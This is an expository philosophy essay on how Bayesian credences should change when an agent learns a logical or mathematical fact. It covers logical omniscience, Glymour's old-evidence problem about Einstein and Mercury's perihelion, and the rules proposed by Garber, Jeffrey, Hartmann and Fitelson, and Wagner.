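# How credences should change when an agent proves or is told a logical fact

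## Why the standard updating rule has no place for learning a theorem

Logical learning is a change in someone's opinions that comes from finding out a truth of logic or mathematics, rather than a fact about the physical world. Someone who proves a theorem, finishes a calculation, or hears the result from a colleague becomes more confident of some things and less confident of others. Mathematicians and physicists do this every working day, but it is a problem for Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that represents opinions as probabilities and studies how they ought to change. The rule that most Bayesians use works well for observations but yields no change for theorems. Philosophers have been trying to repair or replace it since the 1960s.

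### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Most Bayesians accept two norms for credences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. One norm concerns credences at a single time. Take a list of possibilities, exactly one of which obtains, and think of a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. An agent is coherent if her credences obey the axioms of probability:

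- no credence is below 0;
- a proposition that is true in every possibility has credence 1;
- when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

The other norm concerns change, and it needs the notion of a conditional credence, the credence in H on the supposition that E:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(H & E) / Cr(E), provided Cr(E) is above 0.

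Conditionalization is the rule that an agent who learns E with certainty, and nothing more, should set her new credence in H to her old credence in H given E. She does this by lowering her credence in every possibility where E is false to 0, then multiplying her remaining credences by a common factor so that they again add up to 1.

Einstein's general theory of relativity, his theory of gravity, entails that a ray of starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.7 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Suppose that before the eclipse of May 1919 an astronomer has the credences in the middle column (the numbers are invented), and that photographs of the eclipse then establish that the light bends by 1.7 seconds.

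| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true, light bends by 1.7″ | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Theory false, light bends by 1.7″ all the same | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33 |
| Theory false, light does not bend by 1.7″ | 0.7 | 0 |

Her credence in the theory rises from 0.2 to about 0.67. The table has no row for "theory true, light does not bend by 1.7″" because somebody did the mathematics that excludes this case before the update began.

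### Why a theorem changes nothing

Now let the thing she learns be a theorem, T. Two lines are enough:

1. T is true in every possibility, so Cr(T) = 1.
2. For any proposition X, "X & T" is true in exactly the possibilities where X is true, so Cr(X | T) = Cr(X & T) / Cr(T) = Cr(X) / 1 = Cr(X).

An agent who learns a theorem has no possibility to rule out, and so no credences to rescale. The same reasoning applies to a statement like "general relativity entails a deflection of 1.7″", because an entailment is itself a truth of logic or mathematics.

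The underlying requirement, which philosophers call logical omniscience, is that an agent must be certain of every logical truth and never more confident of a statement than of anything that follows from it. Statements that entail each other must then get equal credence. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, asks whether it was irrational to give different credences to the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma, two principles of set theory, before anyone had proved them equivalent, and it is hard to say that it was.

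Bayesians had reasons to adopt the requirement. Pettigrew (2020) observes in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* that it is harmless in the textbook applications, since anyone who understands a problem about the bias of a coin can see how the hypotheses and the possible tosses bear on each other. There is also an argument from betting. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a theorem and 0.1 in its negation. On the usual link between credences and bets, she should be willing to pay 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the theorem is false. But that ticket is worthless in every possibility, so she is sure to lose money, which Bayesians regard as the mark of incoherent credences.

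Bayesian theory also uses logical omniscience to keep credences fixed when an agent learns nothing. Read literally, conditionalization applies only to an agent who has learned something, so it lets everyone else change credences arbitrarily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual remedy is to treat learning nothing as learning a logical truth, which rules out no possibilities and so leaves every credence unchanged. A theorem is a logical truth, so anyone who wants theorems to change credences needs another way to forbid arbitrary changes when an agent learns nothing.

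### A digit of π

An agent who has not computed the 53rd decimal place of π might assign credence 1/10 to each of the ten possible digits. (Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes this state of mind for a far more remote digit, the 10^100th.) If she runs the calculation and finds a 2, her credence that the digit is 2 rises to 1. Her credences that it is even and that it is prime, previously 1/2 and 4/10, also rise to 1.

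She was never coherent, although all of this looks sensible and her ten credences added up to 1. The definition of π entails that the digit is a 2, so by the axioms her credence in 2 should have been 1 all along, and her credence in each of the other nine digits should have been 0. We could instead describe what she learned as the empirical fact that the screen showed a 2, but this doesn't solve the problem. A coherent agent could learn the same fact and so learn something about the computer, but her credence that the digit is a 2 would start at 1 and stay there.

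The statistician Leonard Savage noticed this oddity early, in a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking quoted at the start of a 1967 paper. Savage wrote that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year logic student who has just learned about truth tables and has to check Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. She grows more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true, but according to the axioms, every credence she held along the way was a mistake.

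Schwarz rightly cautions in *Logical omniscience* that "credence" is a theoretical term, so the data are not credences, such as 1/10 in a digit, but people saying that they do not know the 12th digit of π, or complaining of wrong change when they have miscounted. Still, what these people say and which bets they accept will shift once they do the sum, and a theory of rational opinion should account for that shift.

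### Einstein and the perihelion of Mercury

An example from astronomy convinced many philosophers of science that the gap mattered. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets causes most of this motion, 526.7 seconds of arc per century. In 1859 he announced about 38 seconds more that Newton's theory did not explain. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) recounts how he got the figure from records of Mercury crossing the Sun's disk between 1661 and 1848. Simon Newcomb raised it to about 43 in 1882. Some astronomers searched for an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, while others tried changing the law of gravitation. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* covers both efforts.

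In 1907 Einstein told his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit (Weinstein 2022, *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*). In 1913 he and another friend, Michele Besso, tried the calculation on a preliminary version of his theory. Janssen and Renn (2021) transcribe their working notes in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*. The first answer was 1,821 seconds of arc per century, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" next to it. They had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, the result was a hundred times too large. The preliminary theory actually yields 18 seconds, less than half of the anomaly. Einstein kept quiet about the number and went on working on the theory.

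By November 1915 he had new equations. On the 18th he presented an approximate solution for a planet circling the Sun, in which the perihelion advances in each orbit by

3πα / a(1 − e²),

where α is fixed by the Sun's mass, a is half the long axis of the orbit, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. (The preliminary theory leads to the same expression with 1.25π in place of 3π.) For Mercury this comes to 43 seconds per century, against an unexplained 45 ± 5 in the astronomers' figures. He later said that the result had given him heart palpitations.

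Einstein became more confident of his theory that month, and rightly so. In his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence* the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians cannot explain why. Let H be general relativity and E the advance of Mercury's perihelion. In 1915 E was old evidence, meaning evidence that was already certain when someone found that the hypothesis entails or explains it. So Cr(E) = 1, and therefore Cr(E | H) = 1 as well. Bayes' theorem, which is a rearrangement of the formula for conditional credence, then gives

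Cr(H | E) = Cr(H) × Cr(E | H) / Cr(E) = Cr(H).

On this reckoning Mercury gave Einstein no reason at all to favour his theory.

Even if the "± 5" kept Cr(E) slightly below 1, conditionalizing on E could raise the credence in H only slightly. Since Cr(H & E) cannot exceed Cr(H), conditionalizing on E multiplies the credence in H by at most 1/Cr(E). If Cr(E) was 0.95, a credence of 0.20 in the theory could rise to at most about 0.21. In any case, Einstein had no new data on Mercury that November. He had learned that H entails E, which is a logical fact, so a coherent agent would already have been certain of it, and conditionalizing on it would leave the credence in H unchanged.

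Glymour's argument contains two complaints, which Daniel Garber separated in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). The first is that physicists still count Mercury's orbit as good evidence for general relativity, though it no longer raises anyone's credence in the theory. Garber was content to handle this by asking how the evidence would affect someone who did not yet know it. The second is that Einstein's credence actually rose in 1915, and what would have happened if he had not known about the orbit does not explain that rise. The second complaint concerns logical learning. Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, preferred to call it the problem of "new explanation of common knowledge", which is the better name.

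Garber also noted that the puzzle does not arise for a scientist who builds a hypothesis to fit E. Such a scientist knows from the start that the hypothesis fits, and gains nothing by noting this later. Einstein, by contrast, had wanted a theory that explained E for eight years, but his 1913 theory did not explain it, and his 1915 equations might not have either.

Some philosophers accept the Bayesian verdict and defend omniscience as an ideal. David Christensen compares it with ideal chess, which no living player attains. Dogramaci replies that a perfectly rational thinker is one who breaks no norm of rationality, and that no such norm requires unlimited memory or speed. Garber objects that Bayesians tolerated the idealization because they thought it harmless in a theory of empirical learning, yet they cannot describe the Mercury case, a piece of empirical science, while assuming omniscience.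 He adds that not knowing the least prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### What a replacement has to settle

People learn logical facts in different ways. Someone who computes an answer usually has credences in the possible answers beforehand, as with the ten digits. Someone who proves a theorem may arrive at a statement she had never considered, so she has no old credence to revise. Someone who is told a result sees none of the steps, so her confidence should depend on how far she trusts the teller. Real cases mix these. Einstein derived a formula and then put numbers into it, while the mathematician David Hilbert, who sent congratulations the next day, had only Einstein's word. As with the 1,821 seconds, a calculation can be marked as checked and still be wrong.

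A rule for logical learning has to answer three questions. Does the agent learn the theorem itself, an entailment between statements she already had in mind, or only that someone reliable vouches for the theorem? Which of her other credences should change? How much should they change? Raising her credence in the theorem to 1 is easy. In the example of the digit of π, the other changes are easy too, because whether the digit is even or prime follows directly from its value. How much Einstein's credence in general relativity should have risen is much harder to determine, and the derivation does not contain the answer.

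Philosophers have proposed four kinds of rule:

- The agent conditionalizes on the newly recognized entailment, treating "H entails E" as a proposition that can have a credence below 1, which was Garber's answer to Glymour.
- She goes back to her ur-prior, the credences she had or would have had before the evidence came in, repairs it so that it respects the entailment, and applies the old evidence again.
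- She starts from a longer list of possibilities, including impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic but which she has not yet ruled out by experience or thought, and strikes some of them off when she learns a theorem.
- She treats the change as non-evidential, the product of reasoning from what she already has, and answers to rules for reasoning well, as Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, proposes.

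## Conditionalizing on a newly recognized entailment

Garber kept the rule of conditionalization and changed what an agent can apply it to. On his account, Einstein had an intermediate credence in the entailment until November 1915, and then conditionalized on it. With H ⊢ E as shorthand for "H entails E", the rule is

new Cr(H) = old Cr(H | H ⊢ E).

Garber compared this with a rule that the statistician I. J. Good had suggested, on which someone who learns that H entails E should set her credence in E given H to 1, then make her other credences as coherent as she can. Garber objected that this leaves her credence in H undetermined. She has to make Cr(H & E) equal to Cr(H), and she can do so by lowering Cr(H), raising Cr(H & E), or raising both to the same level. The rule also doesn't help with the Mercury case, because when E is old evidence, Cr(E | H) is already 1 and the rule requires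 no change.

Conditionalizing on H ⊢ E gives a definite answer only if a coherent agent can have a credence between 0 and 1 in H ⊢ E. The betting argument for logical omniscience seems to rule this out.

### Garber's enlarged language

That argument condemns bets that lose money in every possibility, so its force depends on what we count as a possibility. Some Bayesians count only what is logically possible in an ideal language of science, one rich enough to express every hypothesis and all of mathematics. Garber calls this global Bayesianism and likens it to building a scientific robot. He prefers a local version, which is more like a hand-held calculator. A scientist applies it only to the sentences that bear on her problem, and it treats each sentence as an unanalysed whole. For example, she relies on the internal structure of "Starlight bends by 1.7 seconds of arc" when she assigns her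 credences and reads the photographs, but the model leaves that structure out. Garber proposes to treat "H entails E" in the same way.

The construction has three steps:

1. Take a language L that contains atomic sentences (infinitely many, if need be) and everything one can build from them with "and", "or" and "not".
2. For every pair of sentences A and B in L, add a new atomic sentence A ⊢ B. Combine these with the old sentences by "and", "or" and "not" to get a larger language, L*.
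3. Count as a possibility every way of assigning "true" or "false" to the atomic sentences of L*.

H ⊢ E is false in some of these possibilities, even if H actually entails E. An agent with credence 0.4 in H ⊢ E therefore wins a bet on it in some possibilities and loses it in others, and no set of bets guarantees her a loss. She must still be certain of the tautologies of L*, which are true under every assignment, but many logical truths are not tautologies of L*.

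So far nothing connects the symbol ⊢ with entailment. Garber adds a condition:

(K) Cr(B | A & (A ⊢ B)) = 1, whenever this conditional credence is defined.

An agent must be certain of B on the supposition that A is true and that A entails B. This is modus ponens in probabilistic form. Garber's official version, (K\*), is Cr(A & B & (A ⊢ B)) = Cr(A & (A ⊢ B)), which also covers cases where the conditional credence is undefined. It follows that an agent who is certain that A entails B has credence 1 in B given A. On the supposition that A has two consequences that contradict each other, she must also be certain that A is false.

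Garber proved that (K\*) does not bring back logical omniscience. Some coherent credences satisfy (K\*) and give every sentence of the form A ⊢ B a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. When A is not a tautology, his proof gives A ⊢ B the same credences as some sentence that is incompatible with A. The agent then has zero credence that A and A ⊢ B are both true, and (K\*) holds because both of its sides are 0. But this agent would drop its credence in A to 0 on learning that A entails B. The theorem therefore establishes that uncertainty about entailments is coherent, but leaves open whether discovering one could ever raise credence in a theory.

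### How the credence in H can rise when E is certain

Garber answered that question with a second construction. Let E be old evidence, so that Cr(E) = 1. Let s be the agent's credence in H and r her credence in H ⊢ E, both strictly between 0 and 1. Since E is certain, she can divide her credence among four cases:

| | H ⊢ E | not (H ⊢ E) |
|---|---|---|
| H true | rs + ε | s(1 − r) − ε |
| H false | r(1 − s) − ε | (1 − r)(1 − s) + ε |

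The first row always adds up to s and the first column to r, whatever ε is. If ε is 0, the agent regards the truth of H and the entailment as independent. If ε is positive, she thinks that they tend to go together. When she learns that H entails E, she discards the right-hand column and rescales the left:

new Cr(H) = (rs + ε) / r = s + ε/r.

In Garber's example, r and s are both 0.4 and ε is 0.14, so the four credences are 0.3 and 0.1 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.5 in the bottom row. When the agent learns the entailment, she raises her credence in H from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, even though she was already certain of E.

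The size and direction of the change depend entirely on ε. With r and s fixed at 0.4, ε can lie anywhere between −0.16 and 0.24, which puts the new credence anywhere between 0 and 1. Coherence and (K\*) do not narrow this range. Garber noted that learning the entailment raises the agent's credence in H exactly when she thinks the entailment is more likely if H is true than if H is false, and that she need not always think so. For example, if H is a hypothesis in biology and E is Kepler's laws of planetary motion, it is hard to see why she would. He wrote that he could not specify, in any illuminating way, when she should.

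### Conditions under which it must rise

In the volume that contains Garber's paper, Jeffrey tried to supply what was missing. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, gives a simplified version of his theorem, in which the credence in H must rise if four conditions hold:

- E is certain, and H has some credence above 0.
- The agent is uncertain whether H entails E and uncertain whether H entails not-E, and she is certain that it does not entail both.
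- Condition (K\*) holds.
- Learning that H settles the matter one way or the other (that it entails either E or not-E) would not lower her credence in H.

We can see why these conditions suffice by splitting the discovery into two stages. She first learns that H entails either E or not-E, which by the fourth condition does not lower her credence in H. She then learns that H entails E. This rules out the case in which H entails not-E, where H would have to be false because E is certain. If r is her credence that H entails E and r′ her credence that it entails not-E, the second stage multiplies her credence in H by (r + r′)/r, which is greater than 1.

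The fourth condition is the doubtful one. As Eells observes, a theory that has more consequences generally has more chances to be wrong, so it would be odd to lose confidence in a theory merely because it has none about some phenomenon. He also points out that if the agent thinks H equally likely to entail E and not-E, the condition cannot hold unless her credence in H is at most one half. His counterexample is an investigator who suspects that Einstein's equations have precise implications for Mercury's orbit and pessimistically expects them to be wrong. Suppose her credences are these (the numbers are invented):

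| What H entails about the orbit | Credence that this is so | Credence in H if it is so |
|---|---|---|
| The observed orbit | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Some other orbit | 0.4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Her credence in H is 0.09 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.39. If she learned only that H entails either the observed orbit or its negation, her credence in H would fall to 0.09/0.5 = 0.18, which violates Jeffrey's fourth condition. Yet if she learns that H entails the observed orbit, her credence in H rises to 0.9.

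The philosopher John Earman found a weaker condition in 1992 that covers her. Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, restates it, and also lists Ilkka Niiniluoto, along with Jeffrey, among those who tried in 1983 to restrict an agent's credences so that Garber's inequality would follow. Earman keeps (K\*) and the requirement that the agent be uncertain, but replaces Jeffrey's fourth condition with

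Cr(H | H ⊢ E) > Cr(H | H entails neither E nor not-E).

Her present credence in H is a weighted average over the rows of the table. The row where H entails not-E contributes 0, and by Earman's condition the last row has a lower value than the first. The first row's value must therefore be above the average, so learning the entailment raises her credence in H.

This is valid, but Earman's condition is very close to the conclusion, and Jan Sprenger has called it circular. Eells weakened Jeffrey's condition as much as possible and ended up restating Cr(H | H ⊢ E) > Cr(H). He concluded that no single justification will cover all cases. An example of Jeffrey's supports him. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the true value of the gravitational red shift, we would suspect that it implied everything, and so was inconsistent. Whether an entailment helps a theory depends on what the theory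 and the evidence are about. That is reasonable, but it means that an agent who follows the rule relies on a judgment she has already made about how H ⊢ E bears on H, and the rule does not tell her what that judgment should be.

### Hartmann and Fitelson: from entailment to explanation

Few theories entail their evidence outright. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, therefore relax the assumptions about what the agent learns. Let X be "H adequately explains E", meaning that H would explain E if H were true, and let Y be "the best competitor of H adequately explains E". For general relativity the competitor is Newton's theory. Their theorem has four premises, all of them comparisons of size, with the agent's background knowledge taken for granted throughout:

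1. Cr(H | X & not-Y) > Cr(H | not-X & not-Y)
2. Cr(H | X & not-Y) > Cr(H | not-X & Y)
3. Cr(H | X & Y) > Cr(H | not-X & Y)
4. Cr(H | X & Y) ≥ Cr(H | not-X & not-Y)

The conclusion is that Cr(H | X) > Cr(H).

According to premises 1 and 3, H is more credible if it explains E than if it doesn't, whether or not its competitor explains E. According to premise 2, H is more credible when only H explains E than when only the competitor does. Premise 4 requires that H be at least as credible when both theories explain E as when neither does.

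The proof uses the fact that Cr(H | X) is a weighted average of the two credences on the left-hand sides of the premises, and Cr(H | not-X) is a weighted average of the two on the right. Each credence on the left is at least as large as each on the right, and one of them, Cr(H | X & not-Y), is strictly larger than both on the right. Since all four combinations of X and Y have nonzero credence, Cr(H | X) > Cr(H | not-X). Cr(H) is a weighted average of these two, so Cr(H | X) > Cr(H). For example, learning X raises the credence in H from 0.4 to 0.55 if the four combinations are equally likely and the credence in H is 0.7 when only H explains E, 0.4 when both theories do, 0.4 when neither does, and 0.1 when only the competitor does.

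Premises 1 and 3 are not enough alone, because learning X can also change the agent's opinion of Y. She might think that if one theory explains E then the other probably does too, and that H is much less credible if both do. Learning X could then lower her credence in H, even though X supports H whether or not Y is true. Premises 2 and 4 rule this out.

The theorem has no counterpart of (K\*) and does not require E to be certain. It therefore uses very little of the meaning of "explains". Any two propositions that satisfy the four inequalities could serve as X and Y.

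### Does the new sentence mean "entails"?

The same worry applies to Garber's original version, and van Fraassen (1988) made it the centre of his criticism in *The problem of old evidence*. Only condition (K) ties ⊢ to entailment in Garber's system, and the tie is weak. As Garber conceded in a note, (K) also holds if "A ⊢ B" is read as "A and B". In Garber's own example, if r and s stay at 0.4 and ε rises to its maximum of 0.24, the agent is certain that "H ⊢ E" is true exactly when H is. Learning "H ⊢ E" then raises her credence in H to 1, just as learning H itself would, even though her credences satisfy every condition of Garber's theorem.

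Van Fraassen imagines a stubborn Bayesian who is sure that every rational change of opinion comes from conditionalizing on something. This person doesn't know what Einstein conditionalized on, so he calls the unknown proposition "H ⊢ E" and declares the problem solved. Van Fraassen thinks that Garber needs at least one more condition to do better than this. It should match the rule of conditional proof, which says that if one can derive B by assuming A, then A entails B. In his version, the agent must be certain of A ⊢ B if A guarantees B according to every credence function in some class of alternatives to her own.

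It is hard to say which class of alternative credences to use. If the class contains the credences she could reach from her present ones by learning more, then anything she is certain of now is certain in every alternative, because conditionalization never raises a credence of 0. So if she is already certain of E, H guarantees E in every alternative, whatever H is, and she must already be certain that H ⊢ E. Van Fraassen proves that under this condition A ⊢ B always gets the same credence as "A is false or B is true", which does not help with the problem of old evidence. To avoid this result, the class would have to include credences on which E is still uncertain, such as those she might have had without the old evidence, but Garber's solution was meant to work without them.

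Van Fraassen reports that neither Garber nor Jeffrey seemed impressed by an early version of this argument, and there is a fair reply to it. In logic, conditional proof establishes that A entails B only if the derivation uses no premises besides A. Van Fraassen's condition in effect lets the agent use everything she is certain of, including E itself, so naturally she can "derive" E. As for meaning, nothing in the calculator makes "H" mean general relativity either, because Garber leaves the meaning of every atomic sentence to the scientist who assigns the credences. This reply rescues the proposal but puts the explanation outside the formal system. If Einstein's credence rose because he understood what entailment is, the model represents that understanding only as the number ε.

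Garber's rules also don't connect entailments to one another. He points out that (K\*) does not make entailment transitive, so an agent may be certain that A entails B and that B entails C, yet doubt that A entails C. When a mathematician proves a lemma, we expect her to grow more confident of the theorems that depend on it, but in Garber's system she will do so only if her earlier credences already connected them. He was willing to add transitivity as a condition, but warned that each addition brings the agent closer to omniscience.

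### Uneven logical knowledge

Eells objects that Garber's agents know too much logic in some respects and too little in others. They must be certain of every tautology of L*, including ones too long for anyone to read. But they may doubt "everything that is F is F", because L* has no symbol for "everything" and the whole sentence therefore counts as atomic.

The scientist may even treat sentences of the same form differently. Suppose that H and E are complicated combinations of simpler sentences, and that H entails E because of how "and", "or" and "not" occur in them. If she has entered each as a single symbol, she may doubt that H entails E. But if she has also entered, in full, two sentences A and B with exactly the same structure as H and E, she must be certain that if A then B. It is hard to see why she would recognize the connection in the second pair but miss it in the first. Howson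 (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, calls this selective blindness.

Garber anticipated part of the objection. He was prepared to require certainty of A ⊢ B whenever "if A then B" is a tautology of L, and thought this would make little difference, since the entailments that matter in science usually depend on more than "and", "or" and "not". But the requirement does not apply to sentences that the scientist has entered as single symbols, so the objection from Eells's pair still stands. Eells would require an agent to recognize simple logical truths but not complicated ones, though he gives no measure of complexity. Garber's model is therefore a poor general account of what a reasonable person may fail to know. The complaint matters less for a scientist with a small problem, who enters only H, E and H ⊢ E and need not worry about unreadable tautologies.

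Howson has two further objections of this kind. One is that Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers makes "H entails E" a statement of arithmetic, so on Garber's account a truth of arithmetic confirms a theory of physics. Howson finds this bizarre, but it seems less so in an actual case. Anyone who corrected the slip in Einstein's 1913 calculation would learn a fact of arithmetic and would rightly lose confidence in his preliminary theory.

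The other objection, to Hartmann and Fitelson, is that a credence below 1 in X is incoherent if the agent's background knowledge includes the standards for a satisfactory explanation. If H does explain E, that knowledge already entails that it does, so X is equivalent to a logical truth given that knowledge. But this holds only for an agent who has worked out what her background knowledge entails, and the whole approach is meant for agents who have not.

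### Which problem of old evidence this solves

Eells sorts cases of old evidence by whether the theory or the evidence came first, whether we ask about the time when someone formulated the theory or a later time, and whether the theory's author designed it to fit the evidence. Conditionalizing on H ⊢ E deals with the case where the evidence is old, the theory is new, and its author did not design it to fit the evidence.

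Eells proposes that something counts as evidence for a theory today if learning it raised the agent's credence in the theory at some point in the past. The discovery that H entails E then still supports H, even though it no longer changes anyone's credence. On this proposal, support depends on the order of learning. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in a theory, 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F, and 0.8 given both. If she learns E first, it raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.7 and so counts as evidence for the theory. If she learns F first, E then lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.8 and so counts as evidence against it. Eells is not very troubled by this, but for those who are, he describes a variant, which he credits to Brian Skyrms, that compares credences with and without E from a fixed starting point.

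Howson thinks the approach misidentifies what confirms the theory, since physicists, including Einstein, count Mercury's motion itself as the evidence. Garber wrote that in such cases the discovery of the entailment, not the empirical evidence, does the confirming. Howson calls this a non sequitur. He grants that the discovery almost certainly raised Einstein's credence, but a drug might also have raised it, and we would not say that the drug confirmed the theory. His own solution compares how probable each rival theory made Mercury's motion, without counting the motion as already known.

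Howson is right about how physicists talk, and Eells's proposal does not help, since it retains the entailment, rather than the orbit, as evidence. But Garber offered his rule to explain why Einstein's credence changed in 1915, which is a different question. A theory of evidential support that uses the correct probabilities from the start does not describe someone who has yet to work them out. Howson ends by calling for a Bayesian treatment of mathematical conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis, and that treatment would need a rule for learning logical facts.

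### Explanations that only make the evidence probable

Kinney accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but criticizes the step from entailment to explanation. In Kinney's example, doctors know that a patient has lung cancer and then discover that smoking explains lung cancer, in the sense of making it more probable. Kinney distinguishes three situations in considering whether the doctors should become more confident that the patient smokes.

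In the first case, the doctors already had the statistics on smoking and cancer. These determine the probability that the patient smokes, so learning that smoking explains lung cancer doesn't change it, and the conclusion of Hartmann and Fitelson's theorem is false. In the second case, the doctors have only just learned the statistics, so they have new evidence and there is no problem of old evidence to solve.

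In the third situation, which involves no statistics, two materials share a warehouse for the first and only time, and a fire breaks out. A chemist later develops a hypothesis according to which they would probably ignite. Premise 1 could be true here, but only if the hypothesis is more likely to explain the fire if true than if false (given that its competitor does not explain it). Kinney sees no reason to assume this about a type of event that has occurred only once. He therefore concludes that the theorem is unsound in some cases and under-motivated in the others.

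Kinney makes a similar complaint about a theorem that Sprenger published in 2015, which uses the credences of an imaginary scientist who does not yet know E. He argues that one of Sprenger's premises is plausible only if true hypotheses tend to explain more than false ones. But economists use Hotelling's model to explain why electronics shops cluster around Tottenham Court Road in London, and it explains the clustering well even though it falsely assumes that everybody lives along a line.

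One objection to Kinney's treatment of the first situation, which he does not discuss, is that an agent can have the statistics without having worked out what follows from them. A doctor with a complete cancer registry on her computer may be astonished, when she runs the analysis, by how much more common the disease is among smokers. If she were logically omniscient, she would already know everything that follows from the registry, but Garber devised his approach for people who are not. Philosophers also dispute the general principle behind Kinney's argument, that explanatory facts have no bearing on a hypothesis once one has the statistics. He takes the principle from William Roche and Elliott Sober, and cites two published criticisms of it along with their replies.

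Kinney considers a scientist who hears from a colleague that H explains E. He sets the case aside because someone must first have discovered the explanation without being told. That may be fair in a theory of how scientists test hypotheses, but the listener still has credences to revise. Kinney also reports Fitelson's suggestion that X could mean "H is predictively accurate with respect to E". If a theory implies that one quantity is always β times another, and the old data turn out to fit a line with slope β, the fit should count in the theory's favour. Kinney agrees, but says that the relation between the theory and the best-fitting line is deductive, so Garber's version already covers it.

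Eva and Hartmann (2019) write in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that no existing solution to the problem is definitive. Their own solution again changes the proposition learned. They propose that a hypothesis gains support when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for the known evidence.

### A credence held in advance

All versions of this rule take Cr(H | H ⊢ E), or Cr(H | X), from the agent's credences before the discovery. So she must already have considered whether the entailment holds, given it some credence, and had a view of how it bore on H. Garber saw this as an advantage over Good's rule, because he thought that how much someone's opinions change when she discovers an entailment depends on how strongly she expected it.

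Einstein probably meets the requirement, because he had long been thinking about Mercury and could wonder, before he did the calculation, whether his new equations would explain its orbit. Garber adds that someone who thinks of a new hypothesis can extend her credences to cover it and its combinations with sentences she already had.

But many people come upon entailments they were not looking for. Suppose a physicist is working on something else and notices that a line of her algebra gives an old, unexplained measurement. She had no credence in "my theory entails that measurement", because the thought had never occurred to her. If she adds the sentence to her language now, she is already certain of it, and conditionalizing on a certainty changes nothing. Glymour's problem arises again, with the entailment as the old evidence. She could ask what credence she would have had in the entailment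 if she had thought of it an hour earlier, but then she is working with credences she never had. Pettigrew extends the difficulty to cases of logical learning in which there is no earlier proposition for the agent to have had a credence in.

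## Revising the earlier prior and applying the old evidence again

The physicist who stumbles on an entailment has no earlier credence in it, but she may well have had a view about how probable the measurement would be if her theory were true. On the rule set out by Jeffrey (1995), in *Probability reparation*, she corrects that view and then counts the measurement again. She takes three steps:

1. She goes back to her ur-prior, which leaves E out.
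2. She repairs it to respect the entailment, so that "H is true and E is false" gets credence 0.
3. She applies to the repaired credences whatever effect E had on the original ones.

She never needs a credence in H ⊢ E. In *Subjective Probability*, a review of Jeffrey's last book, Fitelson (2005) doubted that this advantage was worth the extra assumptions. Jeffrey usually departed from conditionalization for two reasons: people learn some things without becoming certain of them, and sometimes their language has no sentence for what they have learned. Fitelson replied that E is certain in the problem of old evidence, and that Garber had already supplied a sentence for the entailment. That is a good answer for Einstein, who had wondered about Mercury for years, but not for the physicist.

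### Measuring what the evidence did

Step 3 needs a measure of E's effect that an agent can carry over from one set of credences to another. The mathematician Carl Wagner, who generalized Jeffrey's rule, uses the Bayes factor, the ratio of new odds to old odds. For any two propositions A and C,

B(A : C) = [new Cr(A) / new Cr(C)] / [old Cr(A) / old Cr(C)].

If the agent has conditionalized on E, the Bayes factor equals Cr(E | A) / Cr(E | C), which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

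Simpler measures of the effect of evidence, such as the ratio of new to old credence, do not carry over to a different prior. Suppose some evidence doubles one person's credence in A, from 0.3 to 0.6. Someone who starts at 0.7 cannot double her credence, because the result would exceed 1. Jeffrey once proposed carrying over these ratios, but Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* shows that in one of Jeffrey's own examples this gives the agent intermediate "credences" that add up to 441/437. Ratios of new to old odds avoid this problem. The first person's odds on A went from 3:7 to 3:2, a Bayes factor of 3.5, and the same factor takes the second person from 0.7 to about 0.89.

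In reparation the agent carries over the Bayes factor for E against not-E. The factor for H against not-H would be the wrong one, because it depends on how probable H makes E, which is what she has just revised. Let β be the factor for E against not-E, let ur be her ur-prior, and let ur′ be the repaired version. Then

new Cr(H) = [β × ur′(H & E) + ur′(H & not-E)] / [β × ur′(E) + ur′(not-E)].

If E is certain, β is infinite and the formula reduces to ur′(H | E). In terms of odds,

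new odds on H = repaired odds on H × ur′(E | H) / ur′(E | not-H).

After the repair, ur′(E | H) is 1. If the agent keeps the same ur-prior credences in H and in E given not-H, finding the entailment multiplies her odds on H by 1/ur(E | H). Her odds quadruple if she had thought that her theory gave the measured value a one-in-four chance, but rise only a little if she had already expected the theory to yield that value.

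*Old Evidence and New Explanation* (Wagner 1997) extended the method to uncertain evidence and to hypotheses that make the evidence probable but not certain. The first formula covers these cases, with a finite β and a value of ur′(E | H) below 1. The credence in H rises if E is well enough established and the agent discovers that H makes E sufficiently more probable than not-H does.

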